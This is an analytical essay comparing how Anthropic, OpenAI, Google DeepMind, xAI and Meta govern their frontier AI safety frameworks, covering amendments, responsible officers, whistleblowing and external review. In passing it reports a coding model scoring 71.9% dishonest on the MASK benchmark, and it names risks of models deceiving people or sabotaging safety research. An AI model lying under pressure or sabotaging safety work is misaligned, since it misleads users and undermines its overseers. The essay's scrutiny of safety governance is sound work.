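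Anthropic already allows more scrutiny than its policy requires. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October 2026 blog post by thezvi, notes that METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six external researchers the same access to its internal systems and safety practices as employees. It also reports that Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to expand independent AI assessment. The investment partly answers Williams and Freund, but version 3.4 doesn't require it or the researchers' access, so Anthropic could end both without amending its policy.

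### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that language.

The current version commits Anthropic to delaying development or release in two situations involving a model past the research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument about their own, and it must match their safeguards before going ahead. Neither commitment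 applies if competitors are close behind and careless.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly on safety, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards envisaged in the old policy. In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

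Williams and Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They were less worried than some critics, partly because the old pledge had never been absolute. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also accepted that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could force an expensive pause. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a commitment Anthropic wouldn't keep.

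However, a footnote is a poor defense if most readers believed the headline. Williams and Freund themselves note that Anthropic gave the impression the pledge was binding and did not correct it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, asks how far the company benefited from people who acted on its promises. The pledge may have led an employee to join Anthropic, or a legislator to trust the company more.

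Anthropic seems to have followed its amendment procedure. The previous version of its policy required the board to approve changes in consultation with the trust. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* quotes a TIME report that chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously. The announcement doesn't mention the vote or any consultation with the trust, so the consultation remains unconfirmed.

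Anthropic's record of the change is thin. Its update page links to redlines (copies that mark every edit) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. The changelog covers the rewrite in two sentences and a link, but gives five numbered explanations for the much smaller revision of July 2026. A redline of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but Anthropic could easily have listed the commitments it dropped.

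The episode shows the limits of change approval. A board can stop a product team from deleting an inconvenient test, because it doesn't share the team's deadline. It is much less likely to protect a commitment that the chief executive wants to remove to keep the whole company competitive. The directors face the same competitors, and here they all agreed with him. The procedure did ensure that the company's most senior people took responsibility for the decision.

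Barkett and colleagues' test for drift gives a mixed result. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", which points to drift. But the company had also found its thresholds harder to measure than expected, which points to learning. The competitive argument seems to have mattered more, because uncertain measurements would justify redefining the thresholds but not, by themselves, giving up the pledge to pause.

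Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher capability levels, and it treated the research threshold as met less than nine months later. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 based this threshold on the higher of two research thresholds in the old policy. Under the old pledge, Anthropic would have had to have adequate safeguards at that level or stop. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic revised the definition in April and July, had never clearly specified the old safeguards, and might have used the exception in the footnote. Even so, Anthropic gave up the pledge shortly before the pledge could have constrained it.

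Anthropic has since voluntarily slowed down. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The delay is substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But Anthropic chose its length and conditions itself, and the announced reasons don't suggest that the company's policy required any delay.

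### OpenAI's advisers and the leaders who can overrule them

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can accept or reject it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Giving the chief executive the final decision identifies who is accountable for a release, but the chief executive also has the strongest commercial reason to approve it. If the advisory group recommended waiting three weeks for the biological evaluation, the chief executive could release the model anyway. The board would then have to learn of the disagreement and choose to intervene. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to tell the public when its leaders reject the group's advice.

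Amendments to OpenAI's framework follow the same route. The advisory group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. This meets the definition of change approval but is weaker than Anthropic's rule because an amendment can take effect without a board vote. The difference would matter most when a chief executive wanted to loosen the framework and some directors had doubts. Those directors would have to organize a reversal at OpenAI, because the chief executive would not need to persuade the board first, as Anthropic's rule requires.

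OpenAI lets any employee report possible violations of the framework through its company-wide Raising Concerns Policy. The company promises to investigate reports and take corrective action on those it substantiates. Anthropic's version is more specific because it guarantees a recipient outside the officer's chain of command and quarterly updates to the board.

OpenAI's provisions on external review have become weaker. In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI committed to having qualified, independent third parties audit its evaluations. The 2025 version makes outside testing depend on whether OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and whether suitable testers are available, and it doesn't provide for a compliance review. Microsoft does somewhat better because it subjects its framework to internal audit, although the auditors work for the company.

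OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must meet certain conditions, including publicly acknowledging the change. OpenAI's commitments, like Anthropic's, therefore depend on competitors, and OpenAI put this provision in the main text of its framework ten months before Anthropic's rewrite.

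### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke the framework and therefore violated SB 53. The group argued that the High rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

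OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only for a model that combined High cybersecurity capability with the ability to work independently over long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and said it was confident that it had complied with the law. Critics answered that the wording was clear and that if OpenAI meant something else, it should have amended the framework before the release.

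It remains unclear whether OpenAI broke its framework. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on it, and the answer depends on both the wording and a judgment about the model's autonomy. The dispute does show a gap in the frameworks' rules for approving changes. OpenAI explained its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. If a company can decide what a requirement means when it releases a model, it can get the same result as an amendment without following the amendment procedure.

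Anthropic has a similar gap, since its Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". A simple remedy would be to treat any interpretation that loosens a requirement as an amendment. Such an interpretation would then need board approval at Anthropic, and at OpenAI it would need at least a recommendation from the advisory group and a decision by leadership before the release.

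### Voluntary policies and compliance documents

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two documents, one for their own approach to risk and one for legal requirements. Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) announced its compliance document on 28 May, saying that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond the law.

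OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on input from external experts, who is responsible for what, and how the company updates and approves the document. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, two of the systemic risks in the EU Code. The 2025 Preparedness Framework instead tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks. An employee who wants to report that OpenAI has departed from a rule may therefore first have to work out which document contains it.

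The division could also affect enforcement. If SB 53 obliges Anthropic to follow only the compliance framework, the company could amend the Responsible Scaling Policy without board approval and face no penalty for that breach, as long as it didn't misstate its compliance. Courts haven't decided whether a company can limit its liability this way.

The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for creating a weaker second document with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. As thezvi recounts, Amodei defended both the compliance framework and the rewrite of the main policy as necessary for flexibility. That is a reasonable argument for keeping technical details out of a document the state can enforce, because the best tests change quickly. It applies less well to governance provisions, because a company doesn't need much flexibility about whether its board approves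 amendments or whether employees can report violations safely.

### Google DeepMind's review bodies

Google DeepMind has the weakest governance provisions of the three. Its Frontier Safety Framework centers on capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Once a model reaches one, a corporate governance body must accept a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before Google makes the model generally available. Version 3.0, from September 2025, extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

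The February 2025 version gave three examples of such bodies: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It also assigned the AGI Safety Council to periodically review how the company carried out the framework. A council can have more expertise than one officer and may be harder for a product team to pressure. But its members share the responsibility, and because Google listed the councils only as examples, an outsider couldn't tell in advance which one would decide. Meta's April 2026 framework does better on this point because it names responsible officers.

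The reviews cover models, not the framework itself. Google says the framework will evolve, but version 3.0 doesn't name a person or body that must approve amendments, so a reader can't tell who could refuse a product team's request to delete, for example, the biological evaluation.

Version 3.0 also lacks a route for reporting noncompliance. Google may have a suitable internal channel, but the framework doesn't say that employees can report departures from it. Microsoft again does better, because its existing channels for employee concerns also cover its framework.

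Google can use outside testers for its models, but its framework doesn't commit it to an external compliance review. The EU Code, which Google has signed, requires independent model evaluations, with some exceptions, but doesn't require such a review.

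## xAI: provisions removed between 2025 and 2026

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has published at least five versions of its safety framework: two drafts in February 2025, then full versions in August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. By December, xAI had promised periodic internal audits and a protected, anonymous way for employees to report departures from the framework. The June version contains neither promise. None of the five names a responsible officer or anyone who must approve changes.

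| Provision | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible officer | Absent: unnamed "risk owners" | Absent: unnamed risk owners, who also carry out audits | Absent: unnamed risk owners, under incident reporting |
| Change approval | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Noncompliance reporting | Committed: anonymous and protected, but with no stated recipient | Committed, on the same terms | Absent: employees can escalate incidents |
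| External review | Discretionary | Discretionary | Absent, except for information security |

### The February drafts and the missed deadline

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) dates from 10 February 2025, the day the French summit opened, so xAI had a document to show by the Seoul deadline. But the draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", and many of its limits were placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". xAI planned to release an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May.

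xAI (2025) repeated that plan in a second draft on 20 February, which would move the deadline to 20 May at the latest. The full version came out on 20 August, three months late even on that count. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts the delay at six months by counting from the Seoul deadline instead.

In the drafts, xAI said it intended to designate "risk owners", for instance one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyber risks and loss of control. METR found no accountability measures in the draft, possibly because it did not count an intention to appoint people.

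The August version was more complete but less strict in places. In the drafts, xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat of serious harm, but in the August version it "may" do so if it decides this is warranted. The August version also dropped a promise to have outside experts attack Grok's safeguards and the example of one risk owner per area.

### Risk owners and their audits

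In the August text of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), risk owners are responsible for "proactively mitigating identified risks". xAI doesn't specify how many there are, which posts they hold or who supervises them. This is better than a reference to "senior leadership", because each risk should at least be somebody's job. But an outsider investigating a release couldn't find out whose job it was, so risk owners don't count as responsible officers.

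xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, gave the risk owners two more duties. They had to monitor for critical incidents and carry out "periodic audits to enforce framework implementation".

An audit by the owner of a risk is weak because the owner has a stake in the result. If the person responsible for biological risk let a model be released without its biological evaluation, an honest audit would record their own failure. Even a conscientious owner is likely to repeat an earlier mistake. For example, someone who wrongly believes that last year's test covers the new model won't report a missing test. The EU Code reduces this problem by separating risk management from monitoring and assurance.

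xAI's wording didn't require risk owners to audit their own areas, so the owner of cyber risk could have audited the biological work. However, xAI didn't specify how often the audits would take place or who would see the findings. They might have amounted to a self-assessment, which is still useful if it makes someone check whether the tests happened.

### The promise to employees

xAI allowed employees to report concerns about nonadherence anonymously, "with protections from retaliation". The sentence is easy to miss. In both the August and December texts, it appears in a list of information that xAI "may publish" for public transparency and third-party review. The promise itself has no such qualification, so it counts as a commitment.

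The promise was broader than the channel SB 53 requires because it covered all employees, including the product engineer in the postponed-evaluation example, and any departure from the framework. But xAI didn't say who would receive reports or promise to investigate them, so a report about a skipped test might have gone to the risk owner who had approved skipping it.

A lawsuit shows why the recipient matters, though its claims are unproven. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 for repeatedly raising safety concerns. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports his claim that Elon Musk expected proper safety testing but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, resisted it. Ba allegedly fired Kim just before he was due to brief the company's leaders on safety. Financial Express'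 *Is Grok unsafe?* reports a further allegation that Ba misrepresented a coding model's metrics to avoid an audit required by EU rules. Neither xAI nor SpaceX, which now owns it, had commented when the two outlets reported the suit.

Kim was dismissed about a month after xAI published its promise of protection. He had complained openly, so anonymity wouldn't have helped him. He is suing under California law, not the framework. If his account is accurate, the chief executive wanted testing but a manager below him blocked it, so a reporting route that bypassed that manager could have helped.

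### A limit that xAI exceeded within weeks

The August framework set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK. The MASK benchmark compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The watchdog AI Lab Watch pointed this out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, and Drew reported it more widely in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. xAI argued in the model card, the safety summary published with the model, that the risk was low because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and because xAI didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

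AI Lab Watch replied that the limit had no exceptions for capability or purpose. This is true of the sentence that set the limit, but another passage in the xAI framework gives the company some support. It described it as "conceivable" that the benefits of some types of release would outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. The reasons AI Lab Watch quotes from the model card don't refer to this passage. Even if the passage applied, the framework didn't specify who could decide that the benefits were large enough.

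The breach may not have mattered much for safety. AI Lab Watch considers MASK nearly irrelevant to catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, and a 50% limit far too high. Gallagher disagrees with xAI about the purpose of the model, arguing that loss of control is, if anything, a greater risk when a model acts as an agent. Outsiders could detect the breach because xAI had published both a precise limit and the score.

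Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. xAI kept both limits in December and removed them in June.

### What xAI removed in June 2026

The governance section of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, is two sentences long. xAI states that it maintains governance structures and practices designed to meet applicable laws and "ensure the implementation of the processes" in the framework. It adds that these practices include managing risks throughout a model's life and "ongoing legal and compliance reviews".

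The first sentence closely follows SB 53's wording on internal governance practices. The statute requires a description of those practices, but xAI does little more than affirm that it has them.

Compared with December, the June framework no longer contains:

- the periodic audits by risk owners
- the regular review of whether xAI follows its framework
- anonymous reporting of nonadherence, with protection from retaliation
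- a statement that employees have whistleblower protections when they take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies
- the possibility of giving outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of xAI's publications
- the numerical limits for releasing a model.

Risk owners remain in the section on incident reporting, where they are responsible for mitigating risks and monitoring for critical incidents or imminent threats. xAI has added "employee escalation" to the ways it may learn of these. But a skipped evaluation is neither an incident nor an imminent threat, and xAI doesn't offer anonymity or protection to employees who escalate concerns.

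Anonymous reporting appears once, in a list of methods that monitoring a released model "may include". The other methods include user feedback and watching social media for patterns of use, so anonymous reporting seems intended to gather information about how the model behaves. The list doesn't commit xAI to giving employees a way to report that the company has broken its own rules.

xAI also removed details about outside testing. In December, it cited independent third-party assessments of its models' hacking ability and named four organizations that had helped it identify the critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons. The June version omits both passages. It refers to "human expert red-teaming", in which specialists try to make a model misbehave, but doesn't specify whether the specialists come from outside xAI.

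Even the earlier references to outsiders were hard to check. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that the Grok 4 model card originally named the UK AI Security Institute as a tester. xAI removed the name within two days, without announcing the change or updating the document's date, but kept the claim that third-party testing had shown limited hacking ability.

The June text does refer to one outside check, SOC 2 Type II, a report in which independent auditors examine whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. These auditors might find that too many employees had access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but they would have no reason to ask whether xAI had run its biological evaluation.

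The June text hardly covers the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, although this is one of SB 53's required topics. xAI's commitment to independent model evaluations under the EU Code remains in effect.

### What xAI added

In the June text, xAI commits to fully assessing the systemic risks of its frontier models at least once a year and to documenting the results, but not to publishing them. The earlier December text required reviews before deployment but set no minimum frequency for a full assessment.

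xAI also promises to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Evaluations are "a precondition for release of our models for public use". The December text still contained the passage about benefits outweighing the risks identified by a benchmark, and xAI has now deleted it. This closes the exception that might have covered Grok Code Fast 1, but without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether a score like 71.9% would count as acceptable. xAI refers to "risk tiers" without defining them, and it doesn't specify who makes the decision.

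The new triggers for reassessment include the release of an updated model, a serious incident, riskier uses of the model inside xAI's own systems, and reason to believe that the earlier judgment of acceptable risk no longer holds. When one of these occurs, xAI "may" conduct a smaller evaluation, so it could ignore every trigger without violating its framework.

xAI now promises to investigate the causes and effects of incidents, and to give authorities a copy of the incident report when the law requires one. The second promise mostly repeats existing duties and leaves out incidents the law doesn't cover, such as a loss of control that hurts nobody. The December text was only slightly better, because it said xAI "may" notify law enforcement of an imminent threat if it considered this warranted.

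### The postponed evaluation under both texts

Releasing a model without its biological evaluation would clearly depart from the December framework, because xAI could not show that the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. Suppose the risk owner for biological weapons agrees to postpone the evaluation because the launch is close. A few months later, the same person might conduct the periodic audit and conclude that the delay was reasonable. A product engineer could report the missing test anonymously but wouldn't know who would read the report.

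Under the June framework, releasing a new model without the evaluation would also be a breach, because evaluations are required before public release. However, the team could describe the release as an update to a model that xAI has already assessed and argue that a further evaluation is optional. It could use the same reasoning for two more updates.

If xAI carries out the yearly assessment it promises, the missing evaluation should be discovered within 12 months, whereas the December text set no such deadline. But no identifiable person is responsible for making sure the assessment happens on time. The engineer has also lost the promised reporting channel and probably doesn't qualify for the one SB 53 requires, although California's general whistleblower law would still apply.

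In the last step of the example, the team asks to delete the requirement, and neither text identifies anyone who must agree. SB 53 would still require xAI to publish a material change and the reasons for it. In December, xAI also said it intended to publish updates, but it removed that statement in June.

### Possible reasons for the cuts

The June document has no changelog and doesn't explain the deletions. xAI may have published its reasons elsewhere.

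Legal caution may partly explain the removals. California can now fine xAI for breaking its own framework under SB 53, and a vaguer governance section that mainly refers to applicable laws makes few commitments that xAI could break. But xAI published the December text two days before SB 53 took effect and declared in it that the framework complied with the law, so it was apparently willing to accept the legal risk of promising audits and anonymous reporting. If xAI had only wanted to reduce its liability, it also probably would not have added a yearly assessment or a firm rule against unacceptable risks.

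Much of the new structure comes from the EU Code. The xAI framework cites the Code's Safety and Security chapter in two footnotes and now uses terms such as "systemic risk acceptance determination". The December revision had similarly followed SB 53. For example, it replaced xAI's earlier focus on events causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage with the statute's definition, which starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

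Alignment with the Code doesn't explain why the governance section is short, however, because a company closely following the Code's rules on allocating responsibility would have expanded it. xAI may have given the European AI Office a fuller version and published only a summary, as the Code allows, but it doesn't describe the June document as a summary.

The December reporting promise covered everyone at xAI, not only the employees whom SB 53 already covers. It added little for those employees, so it may have seemed partly redundant. Redundancy can't explain the removal of the audits, because California doesn't require internal audits.

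The audits may have continued as "legal and compliance reviews." If legal or compliance staff now check whether xAI follows its framework, they are probably more independent than the risk owners were. The phrase could also mean that lawyers check new products against privacy rules. xAI doesn't specify what the reviews cover, how often they happen or who receives the results.

None of these explanations requires bad faith, and several could be true at once. They explain the new structure and the references to law fairly well, but the removal of the reporting promise less convincingly, because xAI could have kept that single sentence in a framework written for the EU Code, and the law required it to run a similar channel anyway.

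### Responsibility after the merger with SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, merged with xAI in February 2026. In May, Musk wrote that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company" and that its products would come from SpaceXAI (Republic World, *Musk Says xAI Will Be Dissolved as Separate Company*). A week after the June framework took effect, the company announced that its new name was SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

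The framework applies to "xAI LLC" and doesn't mention SpaceX. It appears to be the latest version as of late November 2026, with no replacement under the new name.

The legal duties still apply after the name change, and SpaceX's revenue now counts toward SB 53's threshold. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX listed the California and New York laws and the EU AI Act among the regulatory risks facing its xAI subsidiary. It is less clear how much of the company a violation would affect. The Jerusalem Post, covering the investigations into sexualized images made with Grok, reported that it was unclear whether regulators could shut all of SpaceX out of some markets or only xAI.

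The merger also put a new board above xAI. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, holders of its Class B shares would elect a majority of the directors. This board could oversee xAI's safety work, but the framework doesn't require it to. Anthropic's board, by comparison, must approve every amendment to the company's policy.

Staff turnover makes the unnamed risk owners a bigger problem. Republic World cites reports that 11 of xAI's 12 co-founders had left by April. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* quotes a March post by Musk describing xAI as "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Because the risk owners are unnamed, outsiders can't ask who has taken over when one leaves, and the owners may have changed several times since December without anyone outside the company knowing.

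Several safety groups, including the Midas Project and Guidelight AI Standards, raised xAI's practices with SpaceX's investors in a letter reported by WIRED. Guidelight is a nonprofit co-founded by two former OpenAI employees. One of them, Page Hedley, argued that xAI's poor safety practices could expose SpaceX to more regulatory risk. New York's list of large developers may clarify whether xAI or SpaceX is formally responsible, because it should show which company has filed the required statement.

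## Meta: named officers and a reporting protocol still in development

Meta's first safety framework, from February 2025, left decisions about releasing models to an unnamed "leadership team". Version 2, from April 2026, gives them to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The same two officers confirm changes to the framework and receive reports that the company has broken it. The Chief AI Officer also runs the laboratory that builds the models, so the system depends heavily on one executive's willingness to delay his own products.

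| Provision | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (February 2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible officer | Absent: "senior decision-makers" and a "leadership team" | Committed: Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Change approval | None in the governance section | Committed: both officers confirm updates |
| Noncompliance reporting | None in the governance section | Committed, but with no date: protocol still in development |
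| External review | Discretionary for models | Discretionary for models, absent for compliance |

Version 2 was still in force on 9 July 2026, when Meta linked to it in a report on a new model. Meta may have replaced it since.

### The 2025 framework

Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the French summit. The governance section describes a "centralized review process" that involves senior decision-makers throughout a model's development and release. Research and product teams, joined by other reviewers "as needed", examine the risk that remains after Meta adds safeguards. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards.

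Meta didn't specify which positions were on the leadership team, or whether its members were the same people as the senior decision-makers. Outsiders could tell that the decision went to a high level of the company, but not who made it.

The 2025 framework also allowed Meta to amend its rules while deciding what to do about a dangerous model. If a model appeared to make a catastrophic attack possible, Meta would pause development and look for other obstacles that would still stop an attacker. If it found any, it would "update our Framework with the new threat scenarios" and reassess the model. This makes sense as risk analysis, because a model that removes one obstacle may leave others in place. But the governance section didn't identify anyone who had to approve the update, even though it could move the model into a lower risk category.

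### What the two officers decide

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company first tests a model without safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign it to one of three risk thresholds: moderate or lower, high, or critical. The threshold determines which security measures and safeguards Meta must have in place before it can consider a release. Once the safeguards are working, Meta assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model.

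The Director is responsible for carrying out the whole process, including risk assessments, public reports on each model and updates to the framework. The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director and must provide enough staff, money and computing power for the work. This makes someone responsible for noticing a missing evaluation as well as for the release itself, a clear improvement on both the 2025 text and xAI's unnamed risk owners.

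The framework is inconsistent about who can approve a release. The section on deployment decisions lets "the Chief AI Officer or the Director" decide, so the Director could approve a model alone. The section on accountability requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The deployment section refers readers to the accountability section, so Meta probably intends the stricter rule. Still, if the Director approved a model that turned out to be dangerous, each officer could point to a passage that made the other responsible.

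Under either reading, the Chief AI Officer can approve a model over the Director's objection. The Director has more influence at the earlier stage, because both officers assign the risk threshold. A Director who thought a model was highly dangerous could refuse to rate it as moderate. However, the Director reports to the Chief AI Officer, and Meta doesn't explain what happens if the two disagree.

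### An approver who also builds the models

Alexandr Wang joined Meta in June 2025 as its first Chief AI Officer and leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Meta's company biography, *Alexandr Wang*. The lab created the model Muse Spark, which Meta launched on 8 April 2026, as Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported. Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* describes an August 2025 reorganization that put Wang in charge of the unit developing Meta's main language models.

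Wang also promotes Meta's models. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, he told Axios that it was "very competitive with frontier models" (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). Axios described Meta as trying to keep pace with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had all made major model announcements that week. Wang, who must approve each release, therefore has a strong incentive to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

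One advantage of this arrangement is that the head of the laboratory can stop a launch with a single instruction and can move computing power to a safety test, while a separate risk officer might have to ask others for both. OpenAI's chief executive has a similar combination of roles. But when the approver has this much at stake, someone else needs the power to refuse approval, and Meta's framework doesn't clearly give anyone else that power.

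The most likely candidate is what Meta calls its internal governance function. It is part of a "Lines of Defense" model, a common corporate arrangement in which some staff manage risks and others check their work. The function periodically reviews how Meta manages risk and oversees compliance by "product teams". Meta promises it sufficient access and resources, but doesn't say whom it reports to, whether it can block a release or whether its oversight covers the lab that trains the models.

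Every launch must also pass a company-wide risk review, which verifies that safeguards are in place. The review could catch a missing safeguard even if the laboratory wanted to proceed. Meta doesn't identify who runs the review or who can overrule it.

Meta's board oversees product and regulatory compliance. This could include compliance with the framework, since SB 53 makes a breach of the framework a violation of California law. But the board has no stated role in approving models or amendments to the framework.

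### How the framework can change

Meta promises to have both officers confirm an updated framework before publishing it. "Confirmed by" is less clear than "approved by", but requiring confirmation before publication implies that either officer can block an update. This meets the definition of change approval. The weakness is that the Director is responsible for preparing updates, so one officer confirms their own work and the other confirms a subordinate's. At Anthropic, by contrast, the executives who propose an amendment must persuade the board.

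Meta must update the framework at least every 12 months, so the next version is due by April 2027. It must act sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that the company hasn't been following it. Each update must cover both adequacy and compliance, so Meta has in effect promised a yearly internal compliance check. It doesn't specify who will carry out the check. If the Director does it while preparing the update, the Director will be judging their own work. In the framework's introduction, Meta commits more loosely to a yearly review with updates "as appropriate".

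The change log has two entries, an "initial version" of 3 February 2025 and version 2.0 of 7 April 2026. AGORA's archived copy of Meta's 2025 text is labelled "Version 1.1" and has the same February date, but the log doesn't list that version. Meta may have corrected the document soon after publication and counted both texts as one edition, which would fit its description of the April 2026 framework as the "second iteration". If so, the omission hardly matters, but a one-line entry would have let readers confirm that nothing important had changed.

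A more serious problem is that the long entry for version 2.0 lists what Meta changed without explaining why. In the framework, Meta promises a justification for each modification, "as recorded in the change log". Meta's announcement of the new version, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), gives some general reasons, such as covering more types of risk as models become more capable. It calls the new version "more rigorous" but doesn't mention that Meta also relaxed its rule for the most dangerous models.

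### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

In Meta's 2025 framework, the response to a model at the critical threshold was headed "Stop development". Version 2 changed this to "Develop with Mitigations". For the high threshold, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". In the 2025 introduction, Meta also promised that if a critical risk could not be mitigated, it would "stop development and implement the measures" in a table. The new introduction has almost the same sentence, but without the words about stopping.

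The new rule is less permissive than the headings suggest. The 2025 text already allowed Meta to resume work on a critical model once it had identified adequate safeguards. Under Version 2, Meta must first implement the safeguards and validate that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The critical threshold is also easier to reach. In 2025 a model had to "uniquely enable" an attack, but now it qualifies if continued development could "substantially contribute" to one.

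Other parts of the revision did weaken the rule. Version 2 drops the 2025 text's explicit instruction to pause while Meta investigated, although its conditions for continuing could have the same effect. Version 2's main text requires risk to fall to moderate or lower before development continues, but its summary table requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", which Meta doesn't define. The 2025 text also limited access to a critical model to a small number of experts, while version 2 calls for "heightened access controls" overseen by one or both officers.

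Meta therefore named its decision-makers in the same revision that gave them more discretion. Under the 2025 rule, a critical rating led to a pause regardless of who held the relevant post. The outcome now depends more on how two people interpret words like "acceptable" in version 2, so their independence matters more. A count of governance provisions would miss this change and show only improvement between the two versions.

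It is unclear why Meta made the change. Meta published the new framework six weeks after Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, and the same day it launched a model that needed the high threshold's new "Deploy with mitigations" rule. This timing is consistent with competitive pressure, but Meta also added loss of control as a risk category and promised detailed reports on its models, neither of which makes a launch easier. Barkett and colleagues' test for drift is inconclusive without Meta's reasons.

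### A reporting protocol with the wrong recipients

In April 2026, Meta had a general whistleblower and complaint policy and was "developing further protocols" for reporting departures from the framework. Employees could report confidentially or anonymously under the new protocols. Meta would regularly update them on its response and protect anyone who reported in good faith from retaliation.

This channel would be broader than the one SB 53 requires. All employees, including the product engineer in the postponed-evaluation example, could use it to report any departure from the framework.

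Meta gave no date for finishing the protocol, and it is unclear whether the protocol now exists. In the change log, Meta lists "non-compliance reporting protocols" among its additions and does not indicate that they are unfinished. The provision still counts as committed because Meta plainly promised it, but without a deadline it is hard to say when Meta would have broken that promise. In the meantime, an employee who found a skipped evaluation would have had to rely on the general policy or, if eligible, on the channel required by California law.

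A bigger problem is that every report would ultimately go to the internal governance function and the two officers who rate and approve models. An employee who reports that Meta released a model without a required test is usually complaining about a decision by one or both of these officers. Anonymity may not help much, because the officers could guess who reported the missing test if only a few people knew about it.

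Sending reports to the officers is useful because they can order the test or withdraw the model. The governance function would also receive each report, which makes it harder for the officers to suppress one. But Meta doesn't specify whether the function could investigate the officers or bypass them and go to the board.

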